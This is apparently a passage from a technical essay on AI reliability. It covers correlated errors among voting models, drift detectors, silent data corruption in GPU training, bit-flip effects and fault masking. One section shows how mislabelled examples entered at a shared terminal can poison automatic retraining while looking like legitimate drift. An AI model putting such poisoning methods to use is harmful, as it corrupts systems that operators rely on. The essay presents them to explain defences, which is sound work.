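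Very low failure rates are hard to establish even for ordinary software. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical testing cannot do it. At one failure per billion hours, a machine would run for about 114,000 years on average before failing. Retraining an AI model makes this harder because it produces a new program, and the old test record may no longer apply.

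### What a repair restores

Paglioni and colleagues explain that conventional repair models assume either "perfect repair", which leaves a component as good as new, or "minimal repair", which returns it to its condition just before the failure. They consider neither assumption realistic for most systems, and recommend a more general model that also allows for results between these two and for repairs that leave a system better than new.

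Reloading a network's weights after a bit flip is close to perfect repair, because the copy can match the original bit for bit. But if the network accepts cracked castings because its training set had no dark photographs, reloading only restores the weights that caused the mistake. Reloading also doesn't help when the customer stops accepting hairline marks, because the restored network would still accept them. Retraining can leave the network better than the original on dark photographs but worse on bright ones, so engineers have to test it again before they count it as repaired.

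### Three models and a vote

Redundancy depends most on components failing independently. According to *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, engineers generally accept that hardware wears out independently, but the same conclusion is "not immediate for software". Copies of a program contain the same faults from the start. A second copy of the inspection network therefore protects the factory from a broken server but not from a misjudged casting, because both copies will misjudge it in the same way.

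An obvious remedy is to have different models vote. If three models each classify 90% of castings correctly and their errors are independent, all three err on 0.1% of castings (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) and exactly two err on 2.7% (3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9). The majority vote is then wrong on 2.8% of castings, compared with 10% for a single model.

Now suppose that half of each model's errors fall on the same castings. All three err on those, which make up 5% of the total. On the other 95%, each model errs 5.3% of the time (5 / 95), and if these errors are independent, two or more models err together on about 0.8%. The majority is therefore wrong on 5% plus 0.95 × 0.8%, or about 5.8%. Adding voters hardly helps, because they cannot get below the shared 5%:

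| Share of each model's errors that all models have in common | Majority of three errs | Majority of five errs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| 25% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 5.1% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

This split between shared and independent failures is a version of the beta-factor model, an established tool for common-cause failure. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) applies it to three language-model agents and a program that counts their votes. The voting program's failures set another floor on the system's failure rate, since adding agents cannot make up for them. Even agents built on different models often share a prompt template, a source of evidence and much of their training data, and their providers may have outages at the same time.

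### Knight and Leveson's experiment

The best-known test of independence was an experiment with human programmers. In N-version programming, separate teams write several versions of a program from one specification, and a voter compares the outputs. Engineers were already using related methods at the time of the experiment. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a set threshold. Such a comparison misses any error that both programs make.

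In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification, without discussing it. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 versions on a million further cases, and estimated that a million of these unusual cases would correspond to about twenty years of real use. They counted a failure whenever any of a version's 241 outputs differed from those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

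Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more failed on the same case 1,255 times, about ten times the roughly 126 that their individual failure rates would imply if they failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed together. The shared faults that the researchers analysed all involved programs from both universities, so similar teaching doesn't explain the joint failures. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does at the program's limited precision. Others checked whether three points lie on a straight line but forgot one of the two angles at which they do.

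Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may work less well than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it never works. They had tested one application, with programs of at most about 1,000 lines. Their own data support this caution, since no more than eight versions ever failed together and a vote among all 27 would have been right every time, though few customers would pay for 27 versions. Some proponents of the method attacked the experiment anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

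Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. The study tried 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. On the million cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with an expected 115. Most of the faulty programs failed on two conditions about whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many computed the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake appeared in all three languages.

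Voting still helped, but it removed the mistakes peculiar to one program and left the shared mistake almost untouched. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three, across all 17,296 possible trios. The drop in the average overstates the benefit, because one program failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the failures, and the other two programs in a trio usually outvoted it. Trios that failed at all did so on about 416 cases on average, roughly as many as a typical faulty program did by itself.

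Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues found a similar pattern across 224 programming problems and twelve models in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026). Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved 24% of that potential gain. Using different prompts made almost no difference. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, even though a backup would be most useful on unusual inputs.

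### Correlated errors among language models

Models also share mistakes when they answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Shared mistakes weaken error detection as well as voting. A model acting as judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake, so it overrates models weaker than itself.

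Several researchers express the loss as a number of "effective" votes. If *n* models have errors with an average correlation of *r* (0 for unrelated errors, 1 for identical ones), they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent models. Kohli measured a correlation of 0.39 among the nine judges, which makes them worth about 2.2. By this formula, even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth no more than about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence would predict fewer than one. When they agreed unanimously, they were right 90.9% of the time, which is a much weaker guarantee than nine concurring opinions suggest. Disagreement among the human labellers doesn't explain most of this. Kohli compared the panel with simulated independent judges who found the same items difficult, and difficulty accounted for only 7% of the panel's shortfall on the main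 dataset, or about 13% with a finer division of the items.

Other tasks give similar or worse results:

- In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three vendors' models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among people. By the formula above, the three are worth about 1.2 forecasters.
- In rough estimates of quantities, errors of different small models correlated at 0.59, so that 30 answers were worth 1.65, according to *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026).
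- In competition mathematics, a common method is to run one model many times and take the majority answer. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) explains that the same model repeats its systematic mistakes, and finds that telling each run to use a different strategy doesn't solve the problem.
- In tasks for pairs of agents, *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports that two agents using the same model failed 39.4% and 37.2% of the time. They should have failed together on 14.6% of tasks but did so on 36.3%. Where one agent hands its work to the other, an early failure may cause a later one, but failures were also strongly linked when agents from different vendors worked in parallel.

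A majority vote can be less accurate than the best model in the group. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting provides no way to identify which one. The comparison slightly favors the single model, because the best model can be identified only after marking the answers. A company that cannot test models on its own work may still prefer a vote to choosing one model arbitrarily.

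It is less clear whether better models will share fewer mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies, but Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. Kim and colleagues checked whether two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong, while Nogueira and colleagues checked whether two programs failed the same tests more often than chance would predict. The studies also used different tasks and models, so neither settles the question.

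A designer also may not be able to tell from pairwise correlations how often the majority of models will be wrong, or how often all of them will fail together. Suppose three models each miss 10 of 100 questions and each pair has two misses in common, which fixes the pairwise correlations. If all three miss the same two questions, the majority is wrong on two. If each pair instead shares a different two, the majority is wrong on six, but there is no question on which all three are wrong.

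*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) argues for measuring how often all the models get the same question wrong, since no scheme that picks one of their answers can succeed on those questions. All 67 models tested failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, more than twice the share implied by their pairwise correlations. The estimate is based on only 17 such failures, so the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 8%.

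### Whether resilience is dependability renamed

Dependability engineering already covers much of what is now called resilience. Availability has always depended partly on quick repair, and Avižienis and colleagues already counted changes made to suit new conditions as maintenance. Many of the techniques are old too. *Trustworthy Edge AI* (Sen and Dasgupta, 2026), a chapter on AI that runs on local devices, lists fault tolerance, redundancy, reconfiguration and anomaly detection under resilience, all of which long predate language models. Fraunhofer IKS concedes that people who work on software often use "resilience" as a fancy synonym for old concepts.

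The institute replies that no fixed specification can cover the unforeseeable changes that Laprie included in his definition, so it defines resilience by its aims, as "optimizing utility whilst preserving safety in uncertain contexts". The difference is real but smaller than it sounds, because somebody still has to specify what "safety" means. The institute also warns against leaving the adaptation itself to machine learning, because the safety of machine learning is hard to assure. This warning is in tension with the hope of Moskalenko and colleagues that AI systems may be naturally resilient.

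Paglioni and colleagues offer another reason to keep the two ideas apart, which is that improving one can harm the other. The Space Shuttle's designers aimed for reliability, yet the design had more than 3,000 single points of failure and could not adapt when conditions changed. Conversely, spare components make a system more complex and can create new ways for it to fail. If "resilience" and "reliability" were two words for one property, such trade-offs would make no sense. (Dependability is broader than reliability, so the sceptic has some room to answer.)

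In their proposal of January 2026, written with infrastructure such as water and power networks in mind, Paglioni and colleagues nevertheless define resilience in terms of reliability, as "the reliability of a system's capacity to recover from unreliability". Their formula for the part of resilience that follows a failure is

resilience = (1 − q) × (1 − recovery time / time left in the mission when the failure occurs)

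Here *q* is the reliability still missing after recovery, so *q* is 0 if the system is as good as new. Suppose a system fails at hour 600 of a 1,000-hour mission, takes 40 of the remaining 400 hours to recover, and has a reliability of 0.95 afterwards. Its score is 0.95 × (1 − 40 / 400), or 0.855. An instant and complete recovery scores 1, and one that takes longer than the time left scores 0.

The formula combines the speed and quality of recovery in a single number, which availability doesn't do. But if the same failure occurs at hour 900, an identical repair scores only 0.57, because less of the mission remains. The paper allows *q* to be negative for a system that comes back better than new, but its own definition of *q* rules this out, because a reliability is a probability and cannot exceed 1. Despite the paper's wording, the result is a score for one recovery, not the probability that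 a system will recover. Applying the formula to a trained model would also require measuring reliability after the recovery, which brings back the problems of defining and noticing failures. The formula also leaves out how well the system works during repair, so a factory that catches 90 of every 100 defective castings in that time gets the same score as one that catches none.

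## Detecting that something has gone wrong

Every response to a disruption begins when a person or a program notices it. In the casting factory, neither the slower line nor the repair could start until the supervisor looked at the reject bin. Late detection can also spoil the recovery. Operators who train a large model save checkpoints so that they can resume interrupted work from a saved state. If a faulty processor has been corrupting the model for a week, that week's checkpoints are corrupt too, so the operators need to know when the trouble began. Moskalenko and colleagues consider early detection necessary because they think some weaknesses of AI systems are fundamental and impossible to remove.

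Most detectors compare two things that ought to match, and the choice of what to compare largely determines what they miss:

| Detector | What it compares | Delay | Cost | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-window data test | Recent inputs with older ones | Until enough new inputs arrive | Low, with no labels needed | A new right answer for the same input |
| Error-rate monitor | Outputs with correct labels | Until the labels arrive | High if people do the labelling | Mistakes in cases that nobody labels |
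| Unfamiliar-input detector | One input with the training data | Almost none | A little computation per input | Wrong inputs that look normal |
| Checksum on weights | Stored weights with an earlier record | Until the next check | One pass over the weights | Wrong arithmetic on correct weights |
| Checksum on matrix products | Two routes to the same total | Almost none | Low if the check is well designed | Errors smaller than normal rounding |

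### Comparing recent data with older data

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard way to compare two windows of data, handles one measurement at a time, such as the brightness of each photograph. For every possible brightness, it works out what share of the photographs in each window are darker. Its result is the largest gap between the two shares. A common rule raises an alarm when

gap > 1.36 × √((n + m) / (n × m))

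Here *n* and *m* are the numbers of photographs in the two windows. Random variation alone exceeds this threshold in about one test in twenty.

If the factory compares its latest 500 photographs with 500 from a normal day, the threshold is 0.086. Suppose the lamps fail and every new photograph is darker than every normal one. The gap is then roughly the share of dark photographs among the latest 500, so it passes the threshold after about 43 dark photographs. At ten castings a minute, that takes a little over four minutes, compared with the forty minutes the supervisor took.

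The same test also raises alarms over harmless changes, because it detects changes in the data rather than in the network's performance. With 50,000 photographs in each window, the threshold falls to 0.0086, so a slight darkening that affects one photograph in a hundred can set it off, even if the network still finds every crack. The test also misses harmful changes that don't alter the photographs, such as the customer no longer accepting hairline marks. Testing one measurement at a time misses changes in how measurements relate to each other. If large castings used to be dark and small ones bright, and this reverses, the overall distributions of size and brightness can stay the same.

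### Waiting for correct answers

An error-rate monitor measures harm directly, but only after someone supplies the correct answers. The Drift Detection Method, which João Gama and colleagues published in 2004, tracks the error rate p over i checked outputs and its standard deviation, s = √(p(1 − p) / i). It records the values pₘᵢₙ and sₘᵢₙ from the point at which p + s was lowest, and signals drift when the current p + s exceeds pₘᵢₙ + 3sₘᵢₙ.

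Suppose inspectors have re-examined 10,000 castings and found 2% of the network's classifications wrong. If the true error rate then jumps to 10%, the monitor needs about 350 more checked castings before it signals drift. If inspectors re-examine one in ten castings on a line that handles 600 an hour, checking that many takes nearly six hours. A bank that predicts whether borrowers will default may wait years to learn whether its predictions were right. The long history also slows detection because the 10,000 old results dilute the new ones, so some later methods discard old data once it no longer matches new data.

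The choice of what to label can hide the problem altogether. If the inspectors re-examine only the castings that the network rejected, they will find the good ones it rejected by mistake but never the cracked ones it accepted. The measured error rate might fall while more cracked castings reach customers.

### Inputs unlike the training data

A detector of unfamiliar inputs checks each input separately, so it can hold back a casting before the network's verdict takes effect. The simplest version uses the network's confidence and holds back any casting for which the more likely verdict has a probability below, say, 90%. This works less well than one might expect, because the probabilities of "accept" and "reject" must add up to 1. The network may give "accept" 99% for a photograph of a glove merely because a glove looks more like a sound casting than a cracked one.

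Other detectors measure distance from the training data. They run a photograph through the network, take the list of numbers that one of its later layers produces, and measure how far that list is from the lists for training photographs. Engineers might set the limit on this distance so that 1% of normal photographs exceed it, which means someone has to check about six normal castings an hour. The method fails if the network's later layers have discarded the feature that changed.

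Anomaly detection also fails when a wrong input looks ordinary. It would not have flagged the foundry's out-of-date stock figure of 40 tonnes of steel. A check on the age of the database copy would have caught the error.

### Why most alarms can be false

When disturbances are rare, nearly all of a detector's alarms can be false even if it classifies nearly every window of data correctly. Suppose 1 window in 10,000 is disturbed, and the detector flags 99% of disturbed windows (its sensitivity) and 1% of normal ones (its false-alarm rate). Among a million windows, 100 are disturbed, and the detector flags 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 normal windows, so only about 1% of its 10,098 alarms are correct.

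If each window lasts a minute, the staff get about 14 false alarms a day and a real one about once a week, so they will probably stop checking the alarms. Better sensitivity hardly helps, because even at 100% only about 1% of alarms would be correct. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would raise that share to about half.

Adding a second check with the same error rates would achieve much the same if the two checks made independent mistakes. But two tests of the same photographs often make the same mistake, as different language models do, so it is better to confirm an alarm in a different way, such as having a person inspect the castings. Until it is confirmed, an alarm that is right 1% of the time may justify checking the lamps, but it would be a poor reason to retrain the network automatically.

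### Poisoned data that looks like drift

Attackers can also exploit automatic retraining. Suppose the inspection network keeps learning from verdicts that inspectors enter at a shared terminal, and someone enters several hundred photographs of hairline cracks labelled "sound". The system would receive much the same data if the customer had relaxed its standards. The network's outputs don't match the new labels, so the error-rate monitor signals drift, and retraining then causes the network to classify hairline cracks as sound. The measured error rate falls again because the outputs now match the false labels, so the monitor's record looks like a successful recovery.

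*Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) warns that the statistical tests in common drift detectors "offer no robustness to poisoning attacks". It distinguishes attacks that corrupt individual examples, which can make a system adapt too little or too much to a real change, from attacks that construct a whole false concept, which can send the adaptation in the wrong direction or cancel it. An attacker can also hide real drift by injecting examples that contradict it. According to the paper, systems with few labels are especially vulnerable because an attack may cause them to waste the labels they have.

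Moskalenko and colleagues judged in 2023 that existing detectors could not tell poisoning from drift, and it is not clear that newer ones can. Sen and Dasgupta describe a similar difficulty in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model and send a central server their changes to it, but not their data. The server cannot easily tell a malicious device from one whose users are unusual. Some systems also encrypt each device's contribution to protect privacy, which makes it harder to inspect.

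If the poisoned examples match what real drift would produce, no test of the examples alone can distinguish poisoning from drift. Unless the attacker makes a mistake, detection requires outside information, such as who submitted each label. The factory could also have a trusted metallurgist cut open fifty of the disputed castings.

### Checking the weights and the arithmetic

Detecting hardware faults requires checks on the computation itself. A checksum is a short number computed from a long string of data, and almost any change in the data changes the number. If operators record the checksum of a trained network's weights and recompute it every hour, they will detect a flipped bit within an hour. However, they won't detect errors that were already in the weights when they recorded the checksum.

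During training, the weights change at every step, so there is no fixed record to compare them with. Large training runs usually keep several copies of the model on different machines. Each machine uses different data to compute a gradient, which indicates how to change the weights. The machines then combine their gradients and apply the same update to every copy, so operators can check that the copies' checksums agree. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) points out that this check misses an error in the gradient itself. Combining the gradients spreads the wrong value to every copy, so the checksums still agree.

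A checksum on a matrix product can catch such an error earlier. Neural networks spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, or tables of numbers. The check adds up each row of the product and compares the total with one obtained by a cheaper route. Take two small matrices, written row by row:

A = (1, 2; 3, 4), B = (5, 6; 7, 8), AB = (19, 22; 43, 50)

The rows of AB add up to 41 and 93. The rows of B add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying A by those two totals also gives 41 and 93. If the processor returns 54 instead of 50, the second row of the product adds up to 97, which doesn't match the expected 93. For two matrices with *n* rows and columns, the check takes on the order of n² operations, compared with n³ for the multiplication.

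Rounding makes the check harder. Much AI training uses a 16-bit number format, bfloat16, which is so coarse that it stores 257 as 256. The two totals therefore differ slightly even on a healthy processor, and a check that tolerates this difference can miss a real fault. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, tried matrix checksums on 15 machines that had failed tests for wrong arithmetic. They used a more precise 32-bit format because the check gave false alarms on healthy machines with bfloat16. It flagged errors frequently on only one of the 15 machines. The errors on the others may have been too small to detect or may have arisen outside matrix multiplication. The check also reduced the load on the processors, which may have made the faults rarer.

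The processors often do the additions inside a matrix multiplication in 32 bits and round only the final result. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, therefore sum the rows before the rounding, which made single flipped bits stand out clearly in their tests. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and recomputes them later. Their system, AEGIS, also compares short fingerprints of the two versions, which should be identical.

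AEGIS also deals with the base-rate problem by checking in two stages. When a matrix checksum looks suspicious, AEGIS saves the relevant numbers, repeats that part of the calculation while the processor is idle, and reports a fault only if the results differ in at least one bit. This removes false alarms due to rounding. But if the repeat runs on the same faulty processor and it makes exactly the same mistake, the results will match and AEGIS will not report the fault.

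### Silent data corruption in training runs

In silent data corruption, hardware returns a wrong result without signaling an error. Lei and colleagues repeated the same matrix multiplication about 920,000 times on one faulty GPU (the type of processor that does most of the arithmetic in AI). One entry in the result should have been −8.58 × 10²⁰, but the GPU occasionally returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. Other faults appear only for certain operations or ranges of values.

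Error-correcting memory protects stored data but cannot detect when a processor multiplies two numbers wrongly. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance and found nothing unusual in their temperatures, clock speeds or counts of memory errors. Tests before the GPUs entered service caught only a quarter of the faults, and 40% appeared after about a year. The manufacturer's analysis suggests that heavy use gradually changes the circuits' electrical resistance.

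Such faults are rare on any one GPU, but large clusters encounter them routinely. Google estimated that one affected Gemini training every week or two, and Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of training to them. AEGIS found 18 incidents on 13 GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours, while slowing training by 0.86%. At that rate, a run on 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days, which fits Google's estimate. These figures exclude undetected corruption. Lei and colleagues report that other methods found only one further case after they deployed AEGIS, which is encouraging, though those methods also miss some corruption.

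The usual warning sign in training is the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, but it is unreliable for detecting hardware faults. Ma and colleagues trained identical models on faulty and healthy machines and found that the weights diverged even though the loss curves were nearly the same. In one case, the model on the faulty machine matched its healthy counterpart for about 450 steps and then diverged quickly. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of permanent and intermittent GPU faults, also found that the loss often looked normal despite the corruption, although it rose sharply in extreme cases.

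A faulty machine can change a model's weights without making the model worse. When Ma and colleagues further trained an existing language model on six question-answering tasks, most faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's. Shuffling the training data differently would have changed the models' answers at least as much. But one faulty machine produced models with zero accuracy on two tasks, where the healthy machine's models scored 91% and 87%. On one of those tasks, the loss had jumped near the end of training, leaving no time to recover. Similar jumps on other machines came earlier and did little lasting damage.

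Researchers have also introduced faults deliberately to control where errors occur. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped single bits while training models with 60 million to 1.3 billion weights. Errors in computing the gradients did far more harm than errors in computing the model's outputs. Their detector checks for sudden jumps in the size of the weight updates and repeats the suspicious step. In the smallest model, the faults raised the final loss from 3.50 to 3.61, and the detector brought it back to 3.50 while slowing training by about 1%. The test favoured the detector because no fault could occur during the repeated step.

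*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more worrying pattern in two models of about 130 million weights. Errors in the numbers that determine which earlier words a model attends to barely moved the loss at first but left the largest deviations at the end of training. Many other errors in computing the model's outputs caused bigger jumps that faded. An operator who watches only the loss would notice the less harmful faults and miss the lasting ones. The lasting effect may still be small in absolute terms, since the paper measures it relative to differences between fault-free runs, which were below 0.0005 by the end.

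The two studies also simulated different faults. Xia and colleagues flipped four bits in each of 100,000 numbers at a time, a much heavier disturbance than the other study's single flips. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated a GPU at the level of its logic gates and found that single-bit flips are a minority of the bit-flip errors that hardware faults produce. Results from single flips may therefore be a poor guide to how real faults behave.

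### Finding the faulty machine

Once operators suspect corruption, they have to find its source among thousands of GPUs. They can stop the run and give every GPU a standard test, but many faults appear only with the numbers and operations of the real job. Zheng and colleagues found that synthetic tests missed more than 60% of defective GPUs. Lei and colleagues, citing *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025), report that standard diagnostics catch about 70%. These figures conflict even though all three papers draw on ByteDance's clusters. The tests and the sets of GPUs may have differed, and neither figure can include defective GPUs that were never identified.

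ByteDance's engineers therefore replay the real training job. In one method, they arrange the machines in a grid and replay the work separately on each row and each column. If the second row and the third column give wrong results, the faulty machine is where they cross. The method works only if the fault appears in both replays. One GPU that Lei and colleagues tested went wrong in only one of 50 identical training runs. An operator would need about 150 replays to have a 95% chance of seeing such a fault at least once. Zheng and colleagues found some faults that appear in only one replay in 100 million.

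Replay also requires healthy machines to give identical results, which they don't do by default. Rounding makes the total of a long sum depend on the order of the additions, and that order can change with the network connections between machines. Zheng and colleagues kept the order constant and removed other sources of variation, with almost no loss of speed. Their system, SDCHunter, then runs the same data through two copies of the model on different sets of machines and compares the outputs that each group of layers passes to the next. This narrows the search within hours, so that training can resume without the suspect machines. Engineers then compare every intermediate result from those machines with results from healthy ones to find the first that differs. The system has dealt with 40 incidents.

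Checking everything from the start would be too slow. Checksums at the points where machines exchange data slow the work by 4.3%, but checksums after every operation slow it by 684%. Closer monitoring can also suppress the errors it is meant to detect. When Zheng and colleagues added detailed checks on two defective GPUs, error rates fell. Ma and colleagues saw the same effect on a machine that produced wrong gradients at every step under light monitoring but rarely erred under heavy monitoring.

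Operators can also look for the faulty machine while training continues. Xia and colleagues measure how much each machine's numbers grow or shrink across a layer, and suspect the machine that deviates most from the median of the others. This check and their other protections together slow training by 1.7% to 6.8%. Ma and colleagues suggest using a spare machine to repeat a different machine's work at each step and compare the gradients. In a run with 1,000 machines, the spare could check each one only once every 1,000 steps, so it would soon find a GPU that errs constantly but would probably miss one that errs once a month.

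## Withstanding faults, attacks and changed data

A robust model can keep most of its accuracy during an undetected disturbance without updating its weights. Engineers must prepare it before it runs, either by protecting the numbers it computes with or by training it on the kinds of disturbance they expect. Faulty hardware, hostile inputs and changed data require different preparations, and preparing for one can reduce the protection against another.

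### What a flipped bit does to a weight

The bfloat16 format has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits, which together stand for the number

± 2^(exponent − 127) × (1 + fraction / 128)

The closest such number to 0.01 has the exponent 120, or 01111000 in binary, and the fraction 36. What a single flip does to it depends on the bit:

| Bit that flips | New value |
|---|---|
| Top exponent bit | 3.4 × 10³⁶ |
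| Any of the next four exponent bits | Between 5 × 10⁻²² and 0.00004 |
| Any of the three lowest exponent bits | 0.16, 0.04 or 0.02 |
| Sign bit | −0.01 |
| Top fraction bit | 0.014 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.01007, a change of about 0.00006 |

Xia and colleagues give the general rule that flipping exponent bit *j*, counting from 0 at the low end, multiplies the number by 2^(2^j) if the bit was 0 and divides it by the same factor if the bit was 1. For the top bit, the factor is 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A neuron adds up hundreds or thousands of products of weights and inputs. A single weight of 10³⁶ makes the other products negligible, while a weight that shrinks almost to zero effectively removes only its own product from the sum.

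Experiments fit this arithmetic well. Altenbernd and colleagues introduced faults in one of every ten steps while training a small language model. Flipping exponent bit 3 or 4, which changes a number by a factor of 256 or 65,536, raised the model's loss. Flipping bits 5 to 7 produced results that were not numbers. Flipping the sign and fraction bits made no noticeable difference, and the researchers list no effect for the three lowest exponent bits.

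Trained models react in much the same way. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) describes tests in which researchers injected faults while language models processed their prompts in float16, a format with five exponent bits. On a set of yes-or-no questions, where random guessing would score about 50%, the model Phi scored 62.8% after flips of the top exponent bit and between 80.5% and 92.9% after flips of other bits. In float16, flipping the top exponent bit turns 0.01 into only 655, but that is still large enough to dominate a sum.

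In the same tests, models recovered best from flips in integer formats, followed by float16, float32 and bfloat16. Integers have no exponent, so a flip in an 8-bit integer changes its value by at most about half of its range. Float32 and bfloat16 both have eight exponent bits, so the gap between them probably has more to do with length than with bfloat16's large exponent field, which is the paper's explanation for its weakness. A random flip hits the top exponent bit once in 16 times in bfloat16 and once in 32 times in float32.

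Storing weights as integers limits how far a bit flip can move a weight, but not how much the model's output depends on that weight. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports 500 trials on OPT-125M, a small language model with 8-bit integer weights. Each trial randomly flipped about 3 in every 10,000 bits, altering roughly one weight in 400. Most trials left the model close to normal, but 26 raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, above 100. When the researchers replayed the flips from some of these trials one at a time, they found single flips that could cause the collapse alone, which an average over all 500 trials would have hidden.

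Tests with uniformly random bit flips may also be too mild. Timing errors, in which a circuit delivers its result too late, tend to affect the higher bits. *ReaLM* (2025), which presents a protection scheme for language models, therefore injected errors into those bits.

### Masking hardware faults

The simplest protection is to limit the range of values. If all of a network's weights lie between −1 and 1, software can check each weight as it reads it and replace anything outside that range with 0. The weight of 3.4 × 10³⁶ then becomes 0, which is wrong by only 0.01. Replacing it with the nearest permitted value, 1, would leave an error of 0.99. In bfloat16, software can do better by resetting the top exponent bit to 0, which recovers the exact weight because that bit is 0 in every number smaller than 2 in size.

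Engineers can also limit the values passed between layers to the largest seen in normal operation. A limit set too low will cut off correct values for unusual inputs, and no such limit will detect a small change in a weight, such as from 0.01 to 0.16.

During training, engineers can rescale numbers so that bit flips do less harm. Gradients are often tiny, so many of their exponent bits are 0, and flipping one of these bits to 1 enlarges the gradient. For a gradient of 2⁻²⁰, flipping exponent bit 4 multiplies the value by 65,536. If the software first multiplies the gradient by 2¹⁶, that bit becomes 1, and the same flip divides the value by 65,536 instead. Xia and colleagues do this by scaling up the loss, which scales every gradient equally, and they preserve the final update to the weights. But the top exponent bit stays 0 until a number reaches 2, so modest scaling leaves the worst flip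 as harmful as before.

Error-correcting codes can repair flips that a range limit would miss. *DeepNcode* (2024) applies Hamming codes to 4-bit and 8-bit weights. A Hamming code adds check bits, each of which records whether a group of bits contains an odd number of ones. The combination of checks that fail identifies the flipped bit, so software can flip it back. A 4-bit weight needs three check bits and an 8-bit weight needs four, so the weights take up 75% or 50% more memory. A block of 64 bits needs only seven, or 11% more memory, but the code can then repair only one flip in the block.

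Protecting only the most important weights would take fewer resources, but engineers would first have to find them. In *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019), researchers flipped each bit of a model's parameters in turn and measured how often the model then misclassified its inputs. For a model with a billion 16-bit weights, this would take 16 billion tests.

Engineers can also run a calculation twice and compare the results, or run it three times and take the majority. Repetition catches a passing error in the arithmetic but not a flipped bit in a stored weight, because every run reads the same wrong number. It also doubles or triples the work, unless engineers duplicate only the most important neurons. *ReaLM* rates redundant circuits highly for detecting and correcting errors but poorly for hardware efficiency. (The scheme itself covers only transient errors in computation, partly because its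 designers consider permanent faults fairly easy to detect. ByteDance's trouble with defective GPUs that pass standard tests suggests otherwise.)

Fault-aware training zeroes or alters some of the network's weights at random at each step, then adjusts the network to lower its average loss under such faults. If an output depends on a single weight of 1, a fault that zeroes that weight removes the whole signal, but if training spreads the signal over ten weights of 0.1, zeroing one removes only a tenth of it. Moskalenko and colleagues describe a way to get a similar effect with less computation, by adding a penalty to the loss that discourages the network from relying on any one neuron.

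A network trained this way still needs a range limit, because a weight of 10³⁶ overwhelms ten small weights as easily as one large one. The method is also poorly suited to large language models because retraining them costs so much, and *ReaLM* rates the method's scalability as low. Training against the worst possible weight change instead of random ones is harder still. *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) points out that the software would have to change the same weights both to raise the loss and to lower it.

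### Training against hostile inputs

An attacker can choose the most harmful change to an input, which is much worse than a random change of the same size. Suppose a simple model multiplies the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, adds the results, and accepts a casting if the total is positive. A person would probably not notice a change of 0.01 to every pixel. Random changes of that size mostly cancel out and typically move the total by about 0.01, but an attacker who makes every change push in the same harmful direction moves it by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1.

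Adversarial training therefore minimises the worst-case loss:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over |δ| ≤ ε of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

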